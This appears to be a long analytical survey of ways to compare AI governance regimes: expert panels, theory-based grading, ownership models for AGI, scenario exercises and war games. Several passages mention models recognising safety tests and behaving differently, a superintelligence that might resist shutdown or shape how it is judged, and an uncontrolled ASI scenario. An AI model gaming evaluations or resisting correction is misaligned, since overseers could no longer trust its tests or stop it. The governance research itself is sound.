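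Multi-criteria mapping requires a long interview with every participant, which limits the size of the panel. Participants who choose their own criteria are also harder to compare, and the researchers have to decide whether to group "trust", "consent" and "legitimacy" under one heading. Overlapping bars may disappoint an official who has to choose one regime. But if two informed people rank the regimes in opposite orders because they value different things, the official can't determine which of them to follow by averaging their weights.

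## Assessments from theory and precedent as AI becomes more capable

Analysts can also compare regimes without a panel. They usually take criteria from political theory or the history of international institutions, assess each regime against them, and give it a grade or a written verdict. Readers can see the reason for each verdict and dispute it, which they can rarely do with a panel's average. But the judgements come from one person or a small team, so readers can't tell how many others would agree.

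### Centralised or fragmented governance

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Cihon, Maas and Kemp compared centralised and decentralised governance in the abstract rather than specific proposals. By centralisation they mean the degree to which a single global body coordinates, oversees or regulates AI. Trade is near the centralised end of this scale because of the WTO, while the environment, with its hundreds of separate treaties, is much nearer the decentralised end. They took six considerations from research on such regimes and looked for historical cases of each.

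Two of the six considerations, political power and cost, favour centralisation. The WTO has so much authority that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. No body has comparable authority over the environment, and for decades the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of substitute chemicals that are potent greenhouse gases. On cost, poorer states and charities can follow one forum more easily than a dozen.

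Central institutions have two disadvantages. They are slow to set up and can be brittle afterwards, because a body that fails to adapt or falls under a lobby's control may block better efforts. They also force a choice between wide membership and strict rules. For example, negotiators of the Paris climate agreement dropped most legal obligations so that the American president could join without Senate approval.

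The effect of centralising governance on forum shopping and policy coordination depends on design. States and campaigners can "forum-shop" by taking an issue to whichever body suits them. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from one UN body to another and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. But campaigners against landmines left a stalled forum and secured a treaty banning the weapons. A central body can prevent contradictory policies, though scattered trade agreements gradually merged into the WTO without one, over several decades.

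Cihon and colleagues therefore think a well-designed central body with a manageable mandate would be beneficial, but that locking in a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". Until someone proposes a specific design, they recommend monitoring whether the existing bodies contradict each other, cooperate and fill gaps.

Some of the historical evidence for and against centralisation is weaker than it looks. One comparison meant to show that central institutions are slow uses tariff talks among 19 countries in 1947, which took 8 months, and a round among 125 parties that began in 1986 and took 91 months. Both took place within the same trade regime, so the comparison mainly shows that talks take longer with more parties. The WTO's effect on environmental treaties is an advantage only to people who want the central body to prevail, and an environmentalist could cite it against centralisation.

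Centralisation is only one feature of a regime. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, adds four more: how strictly the regime monitors and enforces, how easily its rules change, whether companies lead it, and how many social harms it covers. He points out that these features depend on one another, and describes regimes for aviation, climate change, organic food and open-source software that combine them differently. An analyst who picked the best setting for each feature separately could therefore end up with an unworkable combination.

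### What the nuclear precedent can support

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of such lessons say the two technologies are too different because inspectors can find uranium more easily than software, private companies rather than states lead AI development, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement on the danger.

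Hatz replies that most uses of the nuclear analogy don't require a close resemblance. Nuclear history supplies concepts such as deterrence, which Hendrycks and colleagues have adapted into a proposal that rival powers threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. It also provides cautionary tales, such as the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. Finally, nuclear history makes ambitious proposals for AI respectable, since great powers once seriously discussed something equally radical.

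This is convincing for the concepts and for the ambition, but there the history is only a source of ideas, not evidence that they would work. Cautionary tales do need some resemblance to the present case, since a nuclear failure needn't carry over to AI if AI is too different for a nuclear success to do so. The Baruch Plan is a warning about AI only if rivals would again suspect an international body of locking in another country's lead. They probably would, but that is a judgement about the United States and China today.

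Researchers also cannot rerun 1946 with a smaller American lead to see whether the plan would have passed. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, argue that the non-proliferation treaty later succeeded because the superpowers had become vulnerable to each other. That may be right, but one failure and one success, decades apart, differ in too many ways to test this explanation.

Analysts can draw opposite conclusions from the same record. Most of the works that discuss an AI agency modelled on the IAEA stress that the IAEA's methods would be hard to transfer. Baker, in another of the 43 works, studied how inspectors verify nuclear treaties and thinks verification could be manageable for AI if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments prepare the methods in advance. Analysts can use a precedent like this to decide what to look for, but not to estimate the chance that an AI inspectorate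 would succeed.

### Comparing owners of an AGI project

Assessments also depend heavily on the choice of precedent. Analysts who expect AGI to be a weapon tend to think of the Manhattan Project, while those who see it as science tend to think of CERN, the European physics laboratory. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2025) prefer Intelsat, the organisation that states founded to own a global satellite network, because they think AGI will probably have mainly commercial uses.

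*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) compares all three with a fourth model, in which one or more companies develop AGI and people and governments anywhere, including rival powers, can buy shares. The host government sets safety rules and can stop unsafe products, but promises not to nationalise the company. Bostrom argues that the model relies on property law that already works and gives powerful people and foreign rivals a stake in keeping the peace. He also considers it close enough to the present situation to be achievable soon.

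Bostrom makes one numerical comparison, using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, if everyone has the same, to 1, if one person has everything. If a nationalised American project belonged equally to all Americans, who are 4.2% of humanity, and to nobody else, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide stock ownership, so open investment is slightly less unequal on this measure.

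Bostrom applies the comparison to influence as well as money, which is doubtful. In his example, some shares carry 1,000 votes each and might go to founders. If 1% of shares carried 1,000 votes and the rest carried one, the holders of that 1% would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom would like votes to be widely spread too, but that depends on the company's charter, not on who owns stocks in general.

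A project run by the United Nations could be more inclusive than the alternatives. Bostrom ranks it below open investment because those now in power would have little reason to support it and it might take too long to set up. His tentative preference for open investment therefore depends heavily on feasibility, and he thinks the case for it is strongest if AGI is near.

### Grading six existing arrangements

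Tony Rost, who directs an institute in Portland, Oregon, that studies the governance of superintelligence, published two papers in April 2026 that apply the same six criteria to very different cases. The first, Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, grades arrangements that already exist. The criteria come mostly from political theory:

- **Legitimacy:** the people whom a decision binds could reasonably accept the public reasons for it.
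- **Accountability:** an independent forum learns what the governed party did, can demand an explanation and can impose consequences.
- **Corrigibility:** someone outside has the authority to correct or halt the AI system.
- **Non-domination:** the people affected can effectively contest decisions.
- **Subsidiarity:** authority lies at the lowest level that can do the job.
- **Institutional resilience:** the arrangement keeps working when a part of it fails.

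For each criterion, Rost defined what would count as strong, adequate, strained or failing. He ordered the cases by what he calls capability asymmetry, the gap between the AI's abilities and those of its overseers. He included the IAEA as a model for AI, and it does not really fit in that order.

| Criterion | Risk scores in US criminal sentencing | US regulation of medical AI devices | EU AI Act | IAEA nuclear safeguards | UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary commitments by leading AI companies |
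| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legitimacy | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Failing |
| Accountability | Strained | Strong | Strained | Strong | Adequate | Failing |
| Corrigibility | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained | Failing | Strained |
| Non-domination | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Subsidiarity | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained |
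| Resilience | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Strained | Failing |

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does best because it can recall a medical device and has often used its powers. It can also approve a range of future changes in advance, so a device that keeps learning needs a new review only if it goes beyond that range. This partly solves the problem of licensing a system that keeps changing. The British institute tests the most advanced models, but it can't demand access to them, require changes or block a release. The companies' commitments come last because the companies write the standards, run the tests and interpret the results.

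The table compares arrangements that serve different purposes, such as sentencing rules and nuclear safeguards. A government can't choose between these, so the table doesn't rank proposals for governing advanced AI. Rost treats each criterion as a necessary condition, so a good grade on one can't make up for a failing grade on another. By that rule the last two arrangements are both inadequate, even though one fails a single criterion and the other fails four.

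Rost counts the grades of "strained" or "failing" to see whether governance gets worse as AI gets more capable. Without the IAEA, the counts from left to right are 3, 1, 3, 4 and 6. He acknowledges that the rise depends mostly on the companies' voluntary commitments. These also have the weakest design of the arrangements. Rost concedes that ordering the cases by the age of the institution would fit about as well. The FDA has regulated since 1906, while the companies' commitments date from 2023.

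He also concedes that another analyst could reasonably grade borderline cases differently. Two of the three he lists are the AI Act's grades for subsidiarity and resilience. If both fell from adequate to strained, the Act would have five poor grades, one more than the British institute, and the counts would no longer rise steadily from the FDA to the companies.

The grades for corrigibility also look inconsistent. Rost fails the British institute because companies cooperate with it only if they choose to. Rost gives the companies' own commitments the better grade of "strained" because companies can correct themselves, although the question was whether outsiders could correct them. Both arrangements deal with the same kind of model, often from the same companies.

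His other main finding is that legitimacy and non-domination are graded poor more consistently than corrigibility and resilience. His explanation is that people have to understand a decision to judge the reasons for it or contest it, whereas a regulator can order a shutdown without knowing how the system works. Among the five AI cases, legitimacy and non-domination each have four poor grades, resilience has three and corrigibility has two. The change to the AI Act's resilience grade would give resilience a fourth.

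Legitimacy and non-domination are both graded strained for sentencing tools, the least capable AI in the table, and for the British institute, so the grades don't show that either gets worse as AI improves. Corrigibility does fall between those two cases, from adequate to failing. Rost writes that cases where legitimacy and non-domination fail first under low asymmetry would count against his claim, and sentencing is close to such a case. These two criteria may simply be hard to meet whatever the technology. The grades fit that simpler explanation, and Rost says six cases can't rule it out.

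The paper is more useful on transparency. The sentencing tool is opaque because its maker keeps it secret, so a law requiring disclosure would solve much of the problem. According to research that Rost cites, recent frontier models can recognise a safety test with nearly 80% accuracy and change their behaviour accordingly, so even an evaluator with full access may not know what such a model will do in use. Rost puts the companies' self-regulation at the far end of the same scale, because there is no outside overseer to inform. But that problem doesn't depend on how capable the AI is, since a company that checks its spam filters against its own rules has it too.

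### A superintelligence with limited authority

The second paper, *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026), describes a regime in which an AI does some of the governing. The AI is far more capable than any human institution, but a constitution restricts it to one task, such as checking compliance with a treaty. Human institutions keep all other powers, can suspend or dissolve the AI's role, and must renew it periodically. Rost also assumes that the AI at least tries to fulfil its mandate.

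He first illustrates each criterion with an existing institution and then applies all six to the superintelligence:

| Criterion | Existing institution | Result for the superintelligence | Type of failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legitimacy | Risk scores in sentencing | Citizens couldn't follow its reasoning even with full access to it | Structural, needs new theory |
| Accountability | Central banks | Transparency, answerability and sanctions would all weaken together | Depends on technical progress |
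| Corrigibility | Roman dictators and emergency powers | No known method ensures that it would accept a shutdown | Depends on technical progress (contested) |
| Non-domination | European Commission | It could interfere arbitrarily, even if it never did | Structural, needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Success at one task would create pressure to give it others | Structural, better design may help |
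| Resilience | Financial regulation after 2008 | A single system would be a single point of failure | Structural, better design may help |

Rost traces the problem to what he calls cognitive comparability, the assumption in theories of government that the people who govern and the people they govern can understand each other roughly equally well. A secretive central bank still has to answer to legislators, who can judge whether it met its inflation target and can replace its governor, so one check can make up for another. With a superintelligence, however, every check depends on whether people can judge its performance, so if they can't, all the checks fail at once.

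One objection is that the result was certain from the start, because the criteria require understanding and the superintelligence is by definition beyond understanding. Rost answers that the same criteria give varied results for existing institutions. In this paper, however, he tests each institution on only one criterion, the one he chose it to illustrate. The 36 grades in the other paper are a better answer. But he also calls the gap in ability "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough for the usual checks to work, which makes it nearly true by definition that the checks fail.

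It is still unclear whether people need to understand an authority if they can judge its results. Rost takes seriously the possibility that they don't, but worries that a superintelligence could influence the measures by which people judge it, and that nobody would know what would have happened without it. How much this matters probably depends on the task. If a superintelligent treaty inspector reported a secret data centre at a certain address, human inspectors could check by going there, but they would have no such check if it reported nothing.

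### Why an order may not survive the next phase

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) list considerations that deserve more weight in policy on superintelligence than in other policy in *Public policy and superintelligent AI*. These fall into four groups: efficiency, allocation (who gets what), population (how many minds there should be, including digital ones) and process. Bostrom and his colleagues call their approach a vector field because it shows the direction in which superintelligence should move a person's views, whatever those views were before. Two people can therefore follow the same advice and still rank regimes differently because they started with different views.

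Rost's two papers suggest which criteria would change most. Subsidiarity is the least informative criterion in his table of existing arrangements, where only the companies' commitments get a poor grade for it, but it is one of the four structural failures for a superintelligence. Such a system could outperform lower levels of government at almost anything, so they would always have a reason to hand over more to it. Corrigibility would change in kind, because the legal power to order a recall, which is what matters for a medical device, isn't enough for a system that could resist.

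The comparison is flawed because people govern the AI in the first paper and the AI governs people in the second, so some of the difference comes from that reversal rather than from greater ability. It still applies directly to the TransInstitution, the proposal that the Millennium Project's panel rated highest, which would use narrow AIs to check whether an AGI keeps to its licence. Those AIs may not understand what they are checking if they stay narrow, and people may not understand them if they become more capable.

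The ranking of two regimes could also reverse for practical reasons. Licensing by expert review works well while reviewers can judge the product, as they can with most current medical devices. Counting chips doesn't require understanding what runs on them, so it should be affected less than expert review as models learn to recognise tests. But it becomes less effective as training gets cheaper, so which regime is better in ten years depends on which weakens first.

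A regime chosen for one phase can also limit what is possible in the next. Cihon and colleagues trace the climate pledges that countries make today back to the Montreal Protocol, through a series of treaties that copied its targets and timetables. This problem is acute for Bostrom's investment model. According to the overview *open global investment comparisons and criticisms*, the model is meant as a temporary arrangement that keeps development fairly safe while humanity finds something better. Yet many of its features, such as treaties against expropriation and data centres spread over several countries, exist to make the company hard to take over. They would equally hinder a government that wanted to replace the model with the better regime.

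### Disputed boundaries between phases

Separate rankings for narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence would help only if people could agree on which phase AI had reached. Critics on the Millennium Project's panel had the same doubt about a UN agency split between narrow AI and AGI.

Differing definitions of advanced AI raise the worry that a developer could forum-shop within the agency, choosing whichever definition led to the more lenient division. The Millennium Project's definition covers systems that learn, edit their own code and act autonomously on new problems. Cihon and colleagues use a survey definition of high-level machine intelligence that requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Bostrom focuses on AGI that could profoundly affect the economy, the labour market and national security. A system that writes its own software and disrupts the economy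 but can't repair a pipe would meet Bostrom's definition and perhaps the Millennium Project's, but not the survey's.

By 2026 the disagreement was also about the present. Glenn judged in 2025 that the world was in the narrow AI phase, and by July 2026 he saw signs of superintelligence. If both judgements were right, the AGI phase, for which his panel had rated its five governance models, lasted less than two years. It is more likely that the phases overlap or that the evidence fits more than one of them.

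The phases are also too broad to capture some important changes. Schiff writes that the popularity of generative AI in late 2022 largely surprised EU policymakers, who had worked on AI for years and had to adapt their approach quickly. Generative AI still counts as narrow in the Millennium Project's scheme. Models that recognise safety tests can count as narrow too, although the scheme assumes that an inspector can test a narrow system and rely on the result.

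Rost suggests dividing systems instead by whether they respond strategically to their overseers. A program that predicts protein shapes may far outperform any person and still behave the same whether or not it is being inspected, so disclosure might be enough to govern it. A less capable system that behaves differently when it recognises a test would need other controls. An agency could divide its work this way without deciding what counts as AGI. But it would have to find out which systems change their behaviour, and it would assign those that hide this best to the wrong division.

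## Scenario exercises that test governance across different futures

Nobody can forecast with much confidence whether licensing or counting chips will weaken first as AI advances. A scenario exercise lets analysts compare regimes without settling that forecast. It goes like this:

1. Choose the uncertainties. These should matter to the regimes and be hard to predict, such as the speed of AI progress or relations between the great powers.
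2. Give each uncertainty a few values and combine them. Two uncertainties with two values each make four scenarios. Drop any combination that contradicts itself.
3. Describe each scenario in enough detail for people to reason about it.
4. Place every regime in every scenario and judge how well it would work.
5. Record where it fails and why. A rival might leave the treaty, for example, or the inspectors might fall behind.
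6. Compare the regimes by a stated rule, or redesign them to repair the failures.

Most published AI scenarios stop after the third step and make governance part of the story. For example, the great powers might sign a treaty in a future that goes well and fail to sign one in a future that goes badly. Such stories can alert officials to problems they hadn't considered. But the two futures usually differ in other ways too, so a reader can't tell how much the treaty contributed. To compare regimes, an exercise has to test each of them in the same set of futures.

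The uncertainties should also be things that the regimes can't change. In its case for scenario planning, Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, points out that one actor may be able to change a feature of the world that another has to take as given. If a treaty might end the rivalry between two states, then whether they are rivals depends partly on the regime, so rivalry can't be a condition for testing it. One remedy is to define the scenario by the states' relations on the day the regime starts.

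### Three rules, three winners

Suppose a panel scores three regimes from 0 to 10 in four futures. All the numbers are invented.

| Regime | Slow, cooperative | Slow, rivalrous | Fast, cooperative | Fast, rivalrous | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 5.5 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 10 | 6 | 5.75 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 6 |

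Regret is how far a regime's score falls below the best score in a given future. In the fast, cooperative future, B scores highest with 10, so C, with 4, has a regret of 6. Across the four futures, in the order of the table, the regrets are 0, 0, 4 and 4 for A; 2, 5, 0 and 0 for B; and 3, 1, 6 and 2 for C.

B has the highest average score, C has the best worst case, and A has the smallest maximum regret. The panel could agree on all twelve scores and still recommend any of the three, depending on which of these criteria it used.

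Someone who ranks options by their average outcome is neutral about risk, and would accept an even chance of 0 or 10 in place of a certain 5. That makes sense for a company that makes many small bets, since its gains and losses roughly cancel out, but it is harder to defend for a decision the world may get to make only once.

A plain average also treats all the scenarios as equally likely. If the slow, rivalrous future had a 29% chance instead of 25%, and the other three shared the rest equally, A would overtake B. An analyst can cause the same change by accident. Suppose she adds detail by splitting the slow, rivalrous future into two versions, one with a trade war and one with a military standoff, and each regime scores the same in both. That future now makes up two of the five scenarios, so its weight rises from 25% to 40%, and A leads B by 5.6 to 4.8.

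The **worst-case** rule suits someone who is very cautious or who believes a low score means an irreversible disaster. Unlike the other two rules, it works with verbal labels such as High and Low. Its weakness is that it ignores every outcome except the worst, so C would still win if A scored 10 in the three other futures.

**Minimising the largest regret** suits someone who wants to avoid being badly wrong, such as a minister who expects an inquiry. But a regret of 4 counts the same however well or badly the regime scores. A falls short by 4 in both fast futures, though it scores a tolerable 6 in one and a terrible 2 in the other. Adding a hopeless option can also change the ranking, as can happen in AHP. Suppose regime D scores 9 in the fast, rivalrous future and 0 everywhere else. Nobody would choose D, but adding it raises A's largest regret to 7, so B now has the smallest.

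The people who bear the consequences have to choose the rule for ranking regimes, preferably before seeing the scores, because a panel can't discover which rule is right by studying the regimes. The same is true of the weights in multi-criteria scoring.

### A day of scenarios in Ottawa

On 26 March 2025, about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa to discuss AI and national security. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister. In the workshop's report, Cass-Beggs and da Mota (2026), in *AI National Security Scenarios*, explain how they built the futures. They combined five possible levels of AI capability in 2030 with two levels of human control and three arrangements of developers (many, two or one). That makes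 30 combinations, of which they chose five:

- **AI Stall:** AI is barely more capable than today, but more reliable and widely used.
- **Precarious Precipice:** AI outperforms people at many tasks and seems to be one discovery away from AGI.
- **Hypercompetition:** Two or more companies or states each control a superintelligence.
- **Hyperpower:** One company or state controls the only superintelligence.
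- **Rogue ASI:** Nobody controls the superintelligence.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota preferred extreme futures because governments tend to neglect them. They skipped AGI as a separate stage because they expect it to lead to superintelligence almost at once. They describe both a stall and human control of a superintelligence by 2030 as "highly unrealistic". Three of the five scenarios depend on one of these assumptions, so a plain average across the set would give 60% of the weight to futures they doubt.

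The workshop tested individual policies rather than whole regimes. Afterwards, Cass-Beggs and da Mota sorted the policies into "no regrets" actions, which would probably help in several or all of the futures, and "necessary bets", which would matter most in one. The "no regrets" actions include protecting whistleblowers and hardening computer systems against attack. The "necessary bets" include an ability to prevent anyone in the world from creating a superintelligence, which is listed under the Rogue ASI scenario.

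"No regrets" is a weaker standard here than in the table above, where a regime with no regret would have to be the best in every future. One item on the list is to encourage widespread use of reliable AI, a policy that a government might well come to regret in Precarious Precipice. In that future, heavy use of AI could gradually push people out of economic and political decisions, and one of the bets is an international limit on adoption. Choosing only reliable tools wouldn't remove the danger because, as Cass-Beggs and da Mota themselves note, systems that obey each user can still do harm in aggregate.

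Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend starting on both the no-regrets policies and the bets, whereas the conventional advice is to carry out the no-regrets policies and only prepare the bets. They argue that AI may advance suddenly and that the cost of acting now is modest next to the stakes. In their view, even a 5% chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible not to have plans. This is a good reason to make plans but a weaker reason to carry out every bet, because they don't estimate the costs and some of the bets conflict. For example, they propose removing regulatory obstacles to adopting AI in the case of a stall, but agreeing on limits to it in the case of the Precipice.

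One part of the exercise came close to comparing regimes. Cass-Beggs and da Mota split Hyperpower into versions that differ only in who controls the superintelligence: the United States, China, another country or entity, or several governments through an international organisation. This is the right design, but the recorded discussions cover only American and Chinese control. In the American version, participants debated the benefits and feared that a rival might launch a nuclear strike before it fell too far behind. In the Chinese version, they named no benefits, and some called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen". Some participants described the United States as Canada's ally, so the contrast may reflect their trust in each country more than how either arrangement would work.

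Joint control is the version closest to the regimes that governments might negotiate, but the summary of the discussions has no entry for it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue for it in a note. They suspect that constitutional checks might not restrain a faction that held both an army and a superintelligence, and that only rival military powers sharing control could restrain each other.

### Scenarios with the governance written in

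The think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG) built its AI scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. Its team listed 25 uncertainties and kept nine, each phrased as a yes-or-no question. One was whether AI could speed up AI research at least threefold, and another was whether the leading American developer was less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. Of the 512 possible sets of answers, the team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It grouped the rest into about ten stories and revised them with 20 outside experts from academia, civil society and government. The final five scenarios, called The Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, have ten endings between them.

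One of the nine questions, on governance, is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, China and the EU, have a binding agreement that restricts the most powerful models. The 512 sets of answers include 256 pairs that differ only in whether this agreement exists. Comparing the scenarios in each plausible pair would have tested the agreement directly. But CFG wanted a small number of stories that differed as much as possible, so Diplomacy and Arms Race differ in many ways besides diplomacy. In Diplomacy, a serious AI incident called the Nova Breach interrupts progress in late 2027, so a reader who prefers that future can't tell whether the agreement or the incident made it better.

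CFG charts the five scenarios by the speed of AI progress and how concentrated development is. The second axis would cause problems in a test of governance regimes because a treaty that moved all large training runs into a few supervised centres, for example, would itself determine how concentrated development became.

CFG's *The closing window for AI governance* draws broader lessons. Regulators take years to respond to a technology that changes within months. The EU's AI Act, for example, took more than three years to pass. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what runs inside it, so states would struggle to verify an agreement. Trust between the great powers is also falling, so serious cooperation may become feasible only after an incident has frightened their leaders. These are good arguments, but the evidence for them comes from outside the scenarios. The incident in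 Diplomacy illustrates the last point but isn't evidence for it, because the team wrote it into the scenario.

The Millennium Project's scenarios also belong mainly to this kind. The Millennium Project (2024) announced Phase 3 of its AGI study in July of that year, after its survey of five governance models had closed. It planned a set of scenarios to 2035 that would run "from failure to success". The five authors are:

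- Ben Goertzel, whose platform SingularityNET was the example for the decentralised model in the survey
- Mariana Todorova, who chairs the Project's Bulgarian node and represents Bulgaria on AI at UNESCO
- David Wood, co-chair of the British node
- José Cordeiro, chair of the Venezuelan node
- Jerome Glenn

The Millennium Project sums up Phase 3 in the question "How might this turn out?" According to its press release of August 2026, it wanted the scenarios, which it sent to peer reviewers, to show how AGI governance could unfold, well or badly. How well governance works is therefore an outcome of each scenario. In Phase 1, the Project had planned to stress-test its models against scenarios, which would mean 25 combinations for its five models and five scenarios. Its Phase 3 announcements describe the range of outcomes and don't mention such a test.

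Other people could still use scenario sets like these to rank governance regimes. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures that officials can use to check whether a policy would work in all of them, but they have to supply the policies themselves.

### More futures than anyone can score

Convergence Analysis recommends scenario planning because expert opinion and forecasting have done badly. AI experts disagree so widely that most of them must be wrong, and their answers change with the wording of a question. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress, forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus did only slightly better than chance. In a later tournament, AI experts and people with strong forecasting records debated the risk of extinction from AI for months, but their estimates did not converge.

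However, planners usually still need forecasts to choose a regime after the exercise. They wouldn't if one regime did best in every scenario, but Convergence Analysis concedes that a strategy will more often work in some futures and fail in others, and that planners then have to decide which group is more likely. The exercise still helps by narrowing what forecasters have to estimate. In the invented example, they would only have to estimate the chance of a slow, rivalrous future.

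The number of possible futures also limits these exercises. Convergence Analysis estimates that people can reason through all the combinations of about four to six uncertainties at most. Hua and Belfield reached that limit when they studied how well the EU could enforce its competition law under different paths of AI development. They considered the key inputs to AI, the speed of development, the capability of the systems, and the number and nature of the actors. These factors have 486 combinations, so Hua and Belfield assessed the law against each factor separately. Their study does test governance, but it covers one body of law and doesn't compare rival regimes.

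But they could then miss how the factors combine. Regime A in the table loses 2 points if progress is fast and 2 if the powers are rivals. It loses 6 when both happen, though an analyst who looked at each factor separately would expect it to lose 4. For instance, fast progress might leave inspectors six months behind, and rival powers might not wait for them to catch up.

Kilian and colleagues considered far more combinations, 15,116,544 in all, from 14 uncertainties. At a minute each, one person working day and night would need almost 29 years to score a single regime in all of them. Instead, they asked experts to forecast each uncertainty and used a computer to find four clusters of answers that fitted together. Convergence Analysis notes that this makes the four scenarios only as good a guide to the future as the experts' forecasts, and that scenarios were used because such forecasts are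 weak.

### Playing the race

In a scenario game, people take the roles of governments and companies, and their decisions produce the story. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) presented an early game as a way to find critical decisions, expose gaps in research and educate the players. That game grew into *Intelligence Rising*. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues draw on 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

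Four teams usually play, two as states and two as technology companies. Each turn represents two years. In a turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions of any kind and divides its research effort among AI projects, and it can keep either decision secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes with dice, and describes the resulting world. If teams have signed a treaty, the facilitator may privately ask each one whether it will comply and tell it how easy cheating would be, based on how much effort went into verification.

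Voluntary restraint mostly failed in the games. Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, and at least one team with strong research usually broke any agreement that was reached. No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, although facilitators offered the choice in almost every game. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that nationalising the companies, especially together with an international agreement, gave players the best chance of a good outcome, though some of these agreements also collapsed because of deception.

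A government shouldn't take this as evidence that nationalisation is the best regime. Only a few games combined it with an agreement, and the teams that managed both may have been more cooperative from the start. The facilitators also influenced the results. They made an American government pass extra checks before it could nationalise a company, to represent opposition in Congress or the courts, so the finding that nationalisation is easier in China partly reflects an assumption. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge this. The three facilitators helped design the game, exchanged lessons as they ran it and helped write the paper. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games.

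The findings about players' behaviour are more convincing. Most games included people who worked in AI or were training to, and many players already worried about safety. If even they wouldn't delay a launch when a rival was close behind, a regime that depends on a company's goodwill at that moment looks weak. But the players were trying to win a game that lasted an afternoon, and their choices put no lives at risk.

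A game could compare regimes if its organisers designed it to. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite a classification by Bartels, who distinguishes games used to explore a system, look for new options, judge the players, or vary the conditions to see how decisions change. In a game of the last type, some groups would start under a treaty with strict inspections, some under one with weak inspections and some with none, while everything else stayed the same. This would still only show how players respond to inspections, because the designers' rules would determine whether inspectors caught a cheat. In 2023 the team added a "policy tree" to *Intelligence Rising*, based on research into policies for frontier AI, but the paper does not cover the games that used it.

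Such an experiment would need many games, because each game is a single observation, however many people play. Suppose ten games under one regime produce six safe outcomes and ten under another produce three. If the regime made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance more than a third of the time. Reliably detecting a true difference between 60% and 30% would take about 40 games per regime, or roughly 80 in all. That is nearly twice as many as the paper drew on from almost four years of *Intelligence Rising*.

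### Vivid stories and convenient futures

Detailed stories can seem more probable than they are. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break, and this group gave the higher probability. But an invasion and a break can't be more probable than a break alone, because every future with both events includes the break. The invasion made the story easier to believe. Scenario writers routinely add such details. In the narrative for Rogue ASI, for example, the superintelligence dismantles the Earth and other planets to build computers.

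Repeated exposure may have a similar effect. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that running the games made them considerably more worried about a race, and above all about a war over AI. They may have learned something from the games, but they may also have watched so many invented wars that a real one came to seem normal. Their own reports aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

Scenario practitioners reply that they don't claim the stories are probable. CFG considered giving likelihoods but decided against it so that readers would take each future seriously. Cass-Beggs and da Mota ask readers to set likelihood aside for a while and consider "What if they occurred?" This is a fair answer if the aim is to prepare an emergency plan, but an official choosing between two regimes needs some idea of the odds unless she adopts the worst-case or regret rule. Without stated likelihoods,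 she will supply her own, and may well give too much weight to the most vivid story. It would be safer to give a rough range of likelihoods, with reasons, than to give none.

Authors can also choose futures that suit their favourite proposal. In the invented example, every regime has a set of futures in which it wins by all three rules:

| Futures left out | Winner by average, worst case and regret |
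| --- | --- |
| Fast, rivalrous | A |
| Slow, rivalrous | B |
| Both cooperative futures | C |

People can reach such a result honestly. Someone who is sure that the great powers will remain rivals would leave out both cooperative futures and conclude that C is best, even though C isn't the best regime in any single future.

CFG's scenarios leave out futures in which developers release powerful models for anyone to download and no large-scale misuse follows. The team was open about this omission. It wanted to limit the number of scenarios and considered misuse more relevant to policy, but it did not exclude these futures because it thought them unlikely. The choice is sensible for a warning, but if someone used these scenarios to test decentralised development, the test would leave out the future that suits that regime best.

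Practitioners have two main safeguards. They can publish what they rejected, as CFG did when it listed 25 uncertainties and its reasons for dropping 16, and they can ask outsiders to object. CFG's team had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but it added a second ending because experts suggested that the powers might settle into a long standoff. When comparing regimes, it would also help to let each regime's supporters add one future and its opponents another.

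### Robust decision making

Robust decision making is a more systematic answer to convenient futures. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed it around 2000 for problems such as climate policy, and water agencies have since used it to plan for droughts. Instead of choosing a few futures, the analysts let a computer generate thousands and look for the ones that matter afterwards:

1. They agree with the decision-makers on the options, the uncertainties and what would count as success.
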